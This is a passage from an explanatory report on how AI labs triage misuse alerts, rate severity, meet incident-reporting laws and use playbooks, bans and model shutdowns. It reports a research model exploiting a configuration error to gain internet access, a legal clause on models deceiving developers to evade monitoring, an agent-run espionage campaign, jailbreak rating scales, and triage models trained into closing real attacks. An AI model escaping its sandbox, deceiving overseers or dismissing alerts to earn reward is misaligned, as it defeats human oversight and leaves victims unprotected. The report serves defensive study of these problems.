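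The person who hears an appeal needs to know what the first reviewer saw. If the file contains only "suspicious hacking activity," that person has to start the review again. They can check a specific claim, such as "scanned 30 unrelated companies in four days and named no client," and the user can answer it, perhaps by producing a contract.

A wrong explanation can also get a correct ban overturned on appeal, because a real scammer can truthfully deny the reason the reviewer recorded. The lab could give the user the general ground for the ban and keep the details for the second reviewer, since a scammer who learns exactly what gave him away will avoid it next time.

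### Models that gather the evidence

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, divides the handling of alerts into filtering, prioritization, correlation and analyst support. Language models can help with all four, but only filtering hides alerts from people.

Banstola and colleagues built a model-based assistant that makes the lookups first-tier analysts used to make by hand, drafts a report and recommends what to do. A person still closes every ticket. The assistant's tools can only read data, so a failed run wastes some time but can't change any of the SOC's systems.

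Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of their final reports, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommendation in 69%. On about a third of the tickets, they deleted the assistant's proposed action and recommended none.

Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned the same tool, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That would look odd at a bank, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tools, and the assistant had no system where it could look that up.

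Analysts put only three tickets through the assistant in the first four weeks, then 105 after it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The model could have invented its text, but a separate tool took the screenshots, so the analysts could check them at a glance. A lab could do the same for its reviewers by linking each sentence in a model's summary to the exact message it describes.

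The researchers estimate that the heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, but they had to compare measured times with analysts' recollections of how long manual work took. Use was voluntary, and nobody independently rechecked the tickets. The 91% therefore shows that analysts found the drafts useful, but not how often the drafts were right.

### Models that close alerts

When a model can close alerts, its mistakes are much harder to see. In Canale's simulation, one set of detectors found 39 attacks, or 53% of the total, and raised about 33 false alarms a day. He then had a language model read each alert and close those it judged harmless. The two models he tried, Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4, closed about 90% of the false alarms. But the first also removed 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the queue and the second removed 12, which reduced the share of all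 attacks still visible to analysts to 30% and 37%, respectively.

Canale next allowed flash-lite to close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the detectors had not rated the risk as very high. This recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day. The other 11 were still lost, so a confidence threshold alone was not enough.

A model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its verdict on an alert is correct. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) found in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* that a model that has just argued for a verdict gives it almost full confidence, whether or not it is correct. They trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the chance that the verdict is correct. An untrained model in the same role gave almost every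 verdict about the same confidence, so no confidence threshold could pick out the alerts that were safe to close.

The authors all work for CrowdStrike, which sells security software, so they have a commercial interest in the result. They used real warnings from company computers, labeled by people, with more than 388,000 for training and 42,686 for the test. The system classified 82.6% of the test warnings correctly. Analysts had said they would accept automatic closing if 98% of the closures were right. The system met that target on the data used to set its threshold, but reached only 90.8% on test data from the following week. Out of every 1,000 warnings it would have closed, about 92 were malicious, rather than the 20 the analysts had accepted. When it was confident that a warning was malicious, it was right 98.9% of the time, almost exactly as intended. The system would therefore be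 better for moving warnings up the queue than for closing them.

A lab shouldn't copy the 98% target. The precision and recall figures that Khanna and colleagues report for other models imply that about 61% of the warnings in that 1,000-warning sample were malicious. If 99% of a lab's alerts are false, a program that closed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time and miss all the misuse.

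*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how models go wrong. One of the four authors works for Google, which sells security products. Their test, ALERT-BENCH, gives a model one alert and lets it search a SIEM for evidence. It contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a simulated attack. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts across five common ways of organizing its work.

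The models often took an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One approach, in which the model searches step by step, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found a record. But a search can find nothing because the model looked in the wrong place. Asking a model to review its own answer made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

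Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that makes alerts harder to close. One model proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first model's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third may close an alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the search has been thorough enough. With the same model, GPT-4.1, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14% for the other approaches.

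That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than a misuse team's usual work because the sample contained few cases in which an attack and ordinary work set off the same rule. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system, although nobody could have picked those rules without already knowing which alerts were attacks.

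### Limits on automatic closing

These results suggest that a lab can let a model rank alerts and collect evidence quite freely but should restrict its power to close alerts. People will see the rankings and evidence and can correct them, but they usually have no reason to look again at an alert that was wrongly closed. Misusers can also shape the text the model reads, so its output shouldn't be the only safeguard.

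The illustrative lab with 100 million conversations a day had about 101,000 alerts after its first check, far too many for people to handle alone. But the lab can reserve some kinds of alert for people to close. If 2,000 alerts a day concerned weapons, 21 reviewers could read them all in about 170 hours of combined work while a model filtered the rest.

Canale tested a similar division. In his recommended system, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close only some of the others. Across three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 judged the other 25 and dismissed none, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it dismissed four of 23. Detection was the larger weakness, since the whole system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds he had kept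 out of the tuning.

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system with a stricter condition. The system writes triage instructions for a model, tests them on 100 past alerts, and accepts them only if the model would have closed none of the real threats. If no instructions pass, people handle all the alerts. The study used alerts from a large company's SOC, and two of its three authors work for Baidu, a Chinese technology company.

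On 150 later alerts of each kind, the model still caught every threat for three of the four kinds. For the fourth, it caught only about 81% of 60 threats, although it had caught all 40 in the earlier test. A perfect record on past cases therefore did not guarantee that the model would catch every later threat. For another kind, the earlier test contained only eight threats, and a model that misses 31% of threats would still have about a 5% chance of catching all eight.

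How a lab trains its triage model matters as well. In one experiment, Canale gave a small model +1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing a real attack. Sending an attack to a person earned +0.5, and sending a false alarm to a person earned nothing. If p is the chance that an alert is real, the average rewards are:

- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- sending to a person: 0.5p

Closing an alert has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.4. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about kinds of attack it hadn't seen, up from 36% before the training. Canale suggests this incentive as a likely explanation but doesn't prove it.

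At a lab where 1% of alerts are real, the same points would make closing every alert the best strategy, and all the flagged misuse would be missed. The penalty for closing real misuse would have to be about 98 points instead of 1 before sending an alert with a 1% chance of being real to a person scored better than closing it. A larger penalty might not be enough in practice, since Canale got mixed results when he raised it to 5.

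### Checking a sample of closed alerts

Chen and colleagues also propose that people check a sample of the alerts a model has closed. If they find even one real threat, the system has to write new instructions. The sample should be random, because the model's confidence may be just as high when it is wrong as when it is right.

Suppose a share m of the closed alerts were real misuse. The chance that a random sample of n alerts contains at least one of them is:

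1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For m = 1%, the chance of finding at least one mistake reaches 95% at 299 alerts and 99% at 459. If reviewers would recognize only 80% of the mistakes, they need to check 373 alerts to reach 95%. Checking 299 alerts at five minutes each takes about 25 hours, which even a small team could manage every week. Reviewers shouldn't see the model's verdict first, since it may influence them.

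A 1% standard is too lax for a lab where misuse is rare. The illustrative lab's second check closes about 99,000 false alerts and 95 real ones a day, so about 0.1% of its closures are wrong. If it closed all 950 real alerts, the share would still be only 0.95%. A sample of 299 would reliably reveal a problem only once the model had closed nearly all the real alerts.

If 0.1% of closed alerts were closed by mistake, people would have to read about 3,100 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Spread over a month, that is roughly 100 alerts, or nine hours of reading, a day. This is manageable for a large lab, but it would be slow to reveal a sudden failure. The lab could check a larger share of closed alerts in dangerous categories, as long as it accounted for the different sampling rates when estimating the total number of mistakes.

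The lab can test the model faster by planting 299 known examples of misuse in the queue and checking whether the model closes any. This measures the share of harmful alerts that the model closes, which is what the lab most wants to know. If the model closes 1% of harmful alerts, 299 examples give a 95% chance of seeing it close at least one. But people write test cases about misuse they already understand, so the lab still needs the random sample to find other kinds.

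Both checks require the text of the conversations. A lab that deletes conversations after 30 days has to draw and read the sample before then. If the text stays with a customer, only the customer can check whether its analysts or their software closed the right cases.

### What the labs disclose about their own triage

In OpenAI's review process, models do most of the sorting before a person decides whether to investigate. Models also screen conversations in stages as they happen. According to a summary by NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use a fast classifier to pick out text about hacking or biology. A model trained for safety then checks the answer and blocks it if it breaks the rules. For two of the three models, Sol and Terra, other classifiers read the activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue.

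People do more of the work in investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of accounts whose Korean-speaking users asked for help with browser extensions and server settings. Each account seemed to stick to a single task, but together the requests resembled the work of hackers that a security firm had linked to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions. A first-tier reviewer who saw only one of the accounts would have had good reason to close the alert.

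Anthropic also combines classifiers with human review, but it has described the stages in less detail. Its 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 come to about 63,000 a day. Reading each case for five minutes would take more than 650 full-time reviewers, so software almost certainly made most of those decisions. The published total doesn't separate automated bans from those a person made or approved.

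In their descriptions, neither company states how many alerts models close without human review, what share of those closures are wrong, or how long the remaining alerts wait. They also don't mention whether anyone rechecks a random sample of closed alerts. A lab could publish the size of such a sample and the number of mistakes in it without revealing to misusers anything about what its detectors flag.

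## Severity tiers for harm that has not yet happened

A severity tier is a rank that staff give to an alert or incident. It determines who responds and how quickly. For example, staff may wake a director for a top-tier incident but leave a bottom-tier one until Monday.

Severity is how bad the harm is or would be, confidence is how sure a reviewer is that the harm is real, and urgency is how soon it may come. Priority, the order in which staff do the work, should depend on all three. A man who tells a model that he will poison a reservoir next spring describes a very severe harm, but a reviewer may doubt him and has months to act. A scammer who is sending fake bank emails this afternoon is doing far less damage, but the reviewer can be much more confident that the harm is real and needs to act immediately.

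Classifier scores make it easy to confuse confidence with severity. In the queue of three alerts, a team could have wrongly labeled the fake restaurant reviews "high severity" because they had the highest score.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps some of these judgments apart. Right after answering, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how high a priority the conversation should have for human review, with one sentence of explanation. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its misses were therefore mostly lower-priority conversations, at least by the stronger classifier's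 ranking. But a middling priority score could mean a probable small harm or an improbable huge one, and a reviewer needs the other fields to tell which.

### The American scale for cyber incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list the system's eight inputs.

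| Input | What it rates |
|---|---|
| Functional impact | Loss of service, from none to the loss of a critical system |
| Information impact | Data lost or damaged, from none to the destruction of a critical system |
| Recoverability | Whether recovery is predictable with existing staff, needs more help, has no predictable end, or is impossible |
| Location of observed activity | How deep in the network the activity was, from its outer edge to safety systems such as fire suppression |
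| Observed activity | What the attacker did |
| Actor characterization | What type of attacker it was |
| Cross-sector dependency | How much other sectors depend on the victim's |
| Potential impact | The national effect if the victim lost all service |

The first three inputs follow incident guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. The break-in to the bookkeeper's mailbox would probably count as a minimal impact on a critical service, because CISA gives email as an example of a critical service. The information impact would depend on whether the forwarded invoices contained personal or proprietary data. Recovery would get the mildest rating because it took a few password resets.

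Each answer has a score and each input has a weight. The OSCE, a European security organization, describes the result as a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

The government's own weights are not the ones in its public example. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* calls its values notional and recommends that organizations choose their own. The score then puts the incident in one of these levels:

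| Level | Color | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Black | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives |
| Severe | Red | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| High | Orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
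| Medium | Yellow | May have such an impact |
| Low | Green | Unlikely to have one |
| Baseline, minor | Blue | Highly unlikely to have one |
| Baseline, negligible | White | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Even this scale mixes severity with the other judgments. Medium, low and minor incidents differ only in how likely the impact is. The word "imminent" makes urgency part of the top level, and the bottom level includes both reports that nobody can substantiate and events that did no harm.

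A federal agency must notify CISA within an hour after its SOC or a similar team identifies an incident, and CISA replies with a severity rating within another hour. If the rating is High or above, CISA suggests that the agency declare a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress within seven days.

An agency can meet a one-hour deadline because most of the evidence is on its own machines. Five of the eight inputs describe damage or activity on systems the defender can inspect, so a plan that nobody has carried out would score low on all five. If all eight inputs had equal weight, a plot against a hospital that scored 0 on these five and 100 on the other three would average 37.5.

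A newer British scale depends even more on damage already done. IT Brew (2025) reported that the scale rates an event by the total financial loss and the number of organizations that lost at least £1,000. An attack that a lab stopped before it caused any losses would not register on this scale.

### What a lab has to rate instead

A misuse team has to judge how badly other people could be hurt, how much the model added to the user's abilities, and how far along the plan is. The possible victims are usually strangers to the lab, such as the freight company in Rotterdam or the pensioners buying bonds that don't exist.

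The model's contribution can be small even when the harm is large. A competent fraudster could write one convincing bank email without Claude, but perhaps not four hundred of them in six languages in a morning. A lab that rates only the harm will overstate its own part in the first email and may miss its part in producing the rest so quickly and in so many languages.

The way security teams rank software flaws offers a precedent for rating how far a plan has progressed. A CISA guide separates a flaw's technical impact from how far exploitation has gone. It distinguishes a flaw with a publicly known method of attack from one that reliable evidence shows attackers have used. A moderate flaw that criminals are already exploiting may therefore need attention before a severe one that nobody has learned to exploit. The same distinction separates a user who asks how ransomware works from one who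 has a list of hospital addresses.

Anthropic also gave a risk score from 0 to 100 to each of 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Summaries of their activity contained 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. Anthropic had far more information about each of these accounts than a first-tier reviewer has about a single alert.

### Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks

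Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks in 2026, after the US government lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Quartz (2026), the company said the episode had shown that the industry lacked a consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and that it was working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and four criteria:

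- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Help that speeds up experts scores higher than help that only beginners need. Output that an expert must sort through to find the useful parts scores lower.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. One that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little work and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
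- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score 0.

Anthropic adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. This partly prevents several mild features from masking a severe one.

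Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one before. If the multiple were five, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1, so a team that treated the levels as evenly spaced would badly underrate the top level.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is automatically rated CJS-0, and a gain can disappear even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious, because the example assumes nothing else could find it. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would provide no capability gain.

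The draft rates a technique, so the tester and the criminal would get the same level if they used the same jailbreak. It comes close to measuring how much the model added, but it does not measure what the user intends or how far the plan has gone. Most misuse also involves no jailbreak worth rating. The scale may soon be replaced. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard score for software flaws.

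### What the cyber classifiers cover

Anthropic published the draft with a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers target. The list is a kind of severity ranking, applied to types of request before anyone knows who is asking.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or medical equipment, removal of stolen data, attacks on the internet's backbone | Block all |
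| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, security tests of industrial or payment systems, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |
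| Outside these classifiers | Fraud without malware, cheating in games, scraping websites, theft from crypto wallets | Left to other classifiers or not considered harmful |

Prohibited activities offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of them.

In the Rotterdam request, listing the freight company's public servers and checking them for a published flaw fall into the low-risk category, while writing code to break in is high-risk. The fake bank email is not on the list if it carries no malware, so a low count of alerts from these classifiers would not measure how much fraud there is.

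### A network tester and a vague question

Expected harm combines severity with confidence, but it can mislead when the harm is vast and its probability is tiny. Suppose one alert concerns the Rotterdam request and another concerns a single vague question about why a dangerous virus spreads so easily.

| Alert | Chance that it is real | Harm if real | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to break into the freight company | 1 in 10 | $2 million | $200,000 |
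| Vague question about a virus | 1 in 10 million | $10 trillion | $1 million |

The question scores five times as high, even though the person asking is almost certainly a student or someone who has just watched a film about an epidemic.

One odd ranking would do little harm, but a lab gets many such questions. Suppose 5,000 virus questions and 300 requests like the Rotterdam one arrive every day, and reviewers can read 1,000 alerts a day. If the alerts are ranked by expected harm, all 1,000 they read would be virus questions. They would find a real plotter about once in 27 years, while requests from about 30 real intruders would go unread every day.

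The ranking also depends on a probability that nobody knows, as it did for the pathogen alert in the earlier queue. To be 95% confident that this probability is no higher than 1 in 10 million, reviewers would have to read 30 million such questions and find nothing. At 5,000 questions a day, the lab would need about 16 years to receive that many.

Expected harm also differs from the benefit of a review. A reviewer who reads a single vague sentence from a user learns almost nothing that the classifier didn't already pick up. If the user later asks where to buy equipment, the two messages together may justify an hour of a biologist's time.

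### A separate track for catastrophic categories

The usual remedy is to take catastrophic subjects out of the common queue and give them their own reviewers and a fixed share of review time. The lab in the example might set aside 100 of its 1,000 daily reviews for biological weapons and rank everything else by expected harm. Reviewers could then read all 300 intrusion alerts. Every case in the separate queue is potentially catastrophic, so reviewers can rank those cases by how specific the request is, how much the model added and how far the plan has gone. The vague question would usually stay unread unless something else turned up on the account.

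This approach still relies on guesses about tiny probabilities, but managers can debate those guesses once a year when they decide staffing, instead of letting them reorder the queue every morning.

Critics rightly object that a separate track draws reviewers toward rare subjects and away from common fraud. If 60% of scam alerts are correct and each review of a real one prevents a loss of $3,000, then reviewing 100 alerts a day would save about $66 million a year. To do as much good with those reviews, the separate track would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 150,000. How plausible that is depends on whether determined attackers need the model's help or could get as much from textbooks.

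A fraud team also gets more feedback than a biology team, because it confirms cases every day and can see whether it is improving. A biology team may go years without a confirmed case, either because its work deters attackers, because there are none, or because it misses them. It can keep growing simply because its subject is serious. This is a good reason to cap its share of reviews and test it with planted cases, but a weaker reason to abolish it, since an epidemic, unlike some fraud losses, can't be reversed.

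### What the law counts as an incident

American legislators have also drawn their lines around rare catastrophes. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
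2. a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Misuse by users could most easily fall under the second item, but the definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the same limits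 on the type and scale of harm.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones.

In the European Union, the duty comes from the AI Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, turns that phrase into numbers. Providers that sign the code have:

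- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

A death ranks third, so the order can't be based on severity alone. It seems to be based on urgency, since a failing power grid can hurt more people every hour.

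| | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough for a reasonable belief |
| EU code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | When the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |

Both states also require a developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

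Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a retail group on March 1 and destroys $2 billion worth of data. The lab learns on April 10 that its model was responsible. It would have until April 13 to report to New York, once the act is in force, until April 15 under the EU code and until April 25 in California. All three deadlines depend on when the lab finds out, so it would have had no deadline during the first 40 days, and would never have had one if it hadn't found out.

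### Whether ordinary misuse qualifies

Most misuse by a lab's users falls outside the two American laws. A bank scam directed by a person does not meet the oversight condition, and its victims are unlikely to lose $1 billion in a single incident. Two million separate scams costing $1,000 each would not obviously count as a single incident. An intrusion at a freight company also falls far below the threshold, even if it does the company serious harm.

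Autonomous agents make the oversight condition harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, in which Claude Code did most of the work against roughly 30 organizations. People had still started the campaign, and a court might have to decide whether their remaining role was "meaningful." Courts would rarely face that question, because few such campaigns cause close to $1 billion in damage.

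Europe's definition of a serious incident is wider, with no billion-dollar threshold and no condition about human oversight. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the AI Act's definition, which covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes one of the listed harms, even indirectly. If the Rotterdam user turns out to be a criminal and gets in, the lab may have five days to report a serious breach. The bank scam is less clear. A pensioner who loses her savings has suffered serious harm to her property in any ordinary sense, but the model may have worked as designed, so lawyers could dispute whether that is an "incident."

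The Commission's draft guidance won't settle this, because it deals with high-risk AI systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance does not address the separate duty on general-purpose models. The firm also lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

All three regimes mostly exclude harm that has not yet happened. If a lab closes the account of someone who was halfway to making a biological weapon, nobody has died and no catastrophic risk has become real. Even the American 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and the one part of that definition that doesn't require harm concerns deception by a model rather than a user's plans. The EU code classes such a case as a "near miss" and calls for data on near misses only where they may be connected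 to a serious incident. These deadlines don't determine whether the lab should call the police.

Chinese rules require action earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, summarizes a 2023 measure under which providers that detect misuse of a model must "promptly" stop the output, fix the problem and inform the authorities. A duty that begins at detection would get the weapon maker reported in time. But the illustrative lab, with its 100 million conversations a day, would have to report about 850 confirmed cases of serious misuse every day, and the authorities would need their own severity tiers to decide which to read first.

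## Playbooks, bans and referrals to the police

After staff rank an incident, they have to act on it, often at night and with incomplete information. Their playbook is a written procedure that lists what to check, what to do and in what order, and who may approve steps that could cause damage.

### Ransomware at a furniture factory

Suppose that at two in the morning the files on an office computer at a furniture factory in Gdańsk start changing their names. The night analyst opens the ransomware playbook and works through five steps:

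1. To confirm the attack, the analyst looks for a ransom note and checks which program is changing the files, since backup software can also rewrite thousands of them.
2. To contain it, the analyst cuts the computer off from the network but leaves it switched on, because its memory may hold useful evidence. The analyst then searches for the same program on other machines.
3. To remove the intruder, an engineer finds out how he got in, closes that route and wipes the infected machines.
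4. To recover, staff restore the files from a backup that predates the break-in and watch the machines closely for a week.
5. To review the incident, the team writes down what happened and what slowed it down, and corrects the playbook.

Staff have to find how the intruder got in before they restore the files, or the intruder can encrypt them again. Some steps also need permission. The analyst may isolate an office computer without asking, but has to wake the plant manager before isolating the server that runs the saws, because disconnecting that server would stop production.

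Published guidance differs only slightly from the list. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, puts a preparation phase first, and CISA's playbooks for federal agencies follow much the same sequence. TechTarget's *How to create an incident response playbook* summarizes the life cycle in NIST's current guidance, SP 800-61 revision 3 (2025), in three parts: detect, respond and recover; govern, identify and protect; and identify improvements. A factory that followed NIST's guidance would treat its backups and access rights as part of incident response long before an attack.

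### Whether responders can use playbooks

According to SCULI, a British research project on infrastructure security, many playbooks are still prose or flow charts, typically on paper in the SOC. Shaked et al. (2022) consider free-form playbooks error-prone, often verbose, and potentially hard to follow when several people have to coordinate quickly in a real response.

*How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) assessed frameworks that organizations use to write playbooks, including through a field test with five staff and three unannounced exercises. It found that playbooks can simplify and support a response, but that those written with the frameworks often lacked enough detail for real use, particularly for junior technicians. Five people are too few to measure how much a playbook speeds up their work, but the complaint about detail is easy to believe. An experienced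 analyst can follow the instruction "Isolate the affected machine", but a new analyst working alone also needs to know which program to open and which button to press.

Experts who check a playbook may not notice that it is too vague. SCULI mentions recent work that found a lack of specificity even in playbooks that experts had rated highly for completeness and correctness. A lab's playbook could have the same problem if it told reviewers to "refer credible threats to the police." Two reviewers can agree with that instruction and still disagree about whether a threat in the same conversation is credible.

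### From a refusal to a shutdown

A misuse team can do more than refuse or ban. The possible actions run roughly from mild to severe:

| Action | Example | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model won't write the bank email | One answer |
| Warn | The lab tells the user which rule the request broke | Some annoyance or worry |
| Limit | The lab caps requests per hour or switches off one tool | Slower work or a lost feature |
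| Check identity | The user must show a photo ID to continue | Privacy, and access for people without papers |
| Suspend | The lab locks the account during a review | Days of work |
| Ban | The lab closes the account | The account and whatever the user kept in it |
| Tell a victim or the police | The lab reports a threat of violence | A frightening visit and perhaps a police record |
| Restrict the model | The lab withdraws a feature or the whole model | A loss for every user |

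The order is only rough. A lab could warn the freight company in Rotterdam about a flaw in its servers without naming the user who looked for it, which would be milder for that user than a ban. Labs can also combine actions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that first suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. If the record is bad enough, a person reviews it and reports the user to the authorities.

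Restricting the model itself takes the most preparation, because it hurts people who have done nothing wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed an early framework for it in *Deployment corrections*. It covers cases where testing before release misses a danger, or where users later find ways to make the model more capable. A lab could then block or approve particular users, cap how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The four stages of the process, adapted from cybersecurity, are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They suggest that a SOC would be suited to much of this work, though they accept that a trust and safety team might do large parts of it.

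In one of the paper's scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which lets users' agents run without long interruptions. Journalists then discover that an opposition movement is using such agents to destabilize the government of a small country. The company's SOC sees the story, and its manager calls an emergency meeting with the head of information security. They have a playbook for dangerous new uses of a released model. They restore the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers, such as emergency services, and keep it for several months while they identify the attackers.

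The list of approved customers lets the company act within hours without cutting off an ambulance service. In a second scenario, attackers use a leaked model to get dangerous answers out of a stronger one. The company considers keeping the stronger model available to approved customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

By November 2026 OpenAI had working versions of some of these tools. EconoTimes reported that its Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, and that the most capable research models' output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

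Those responses are fast and decisive, but they concern models that no customer depends on. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other companies had built much on either. They worried that developers would become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers relied on it, a reluctance that a 35-second switch doesn't remove.

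OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for incidents in general, including those involving released models. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event is an incident, rate its severity, contain it and look for the root cause, and they may write a retrospective. A SOC manager could follow this plan without much explanation. However, the public description doesn't match severities to actions or give the rank needed to approve each action. Stevens and colleagues found the same lack of detail in SOC playbooks.

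How quickly a lab needs to respond depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer a month to repair its safeguards or restrict access once it expects the risk to exceed a set limit. In their example simulation, someone discovers a jailbreak that works on any question, and the risk takes three months to reach the limit, so a month is quick enough. A month would be far too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause a disaster in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that kind of threat as an open problem.

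### How much a ban delays a misuser

The analyst in Gdańsk contains the attack by disconnecting a computer the factory owns. A lab that bans a scammer closes one account on a service almost anyone can join. The scammer can sign up with another email address, borrow a friend's account, buy a stolen key or go to a different lab. He can also download a model and run it on his own computer, where restrictions like those O'Brien and colleagues propose are largely unenforceable.

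A ban also shows the scammer that the lab has noticed him, and the lab can no longer see what he does next. Watching the account for another week may reveal more of the scheme. Watching is easier to justify if the model keeps refusing his requests.

Still, a ban costs a misuser time, and some people give up when a plan takes too long. Clymer and colleagues turn this into an estimate. Let r be the number of answers a person needs from the model, Q the number they could use per day if nothing stood in the way, and E(r) the time they spend evading the safeguards to get r answers. Then:

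time needed = r ÷ Q + E(r)

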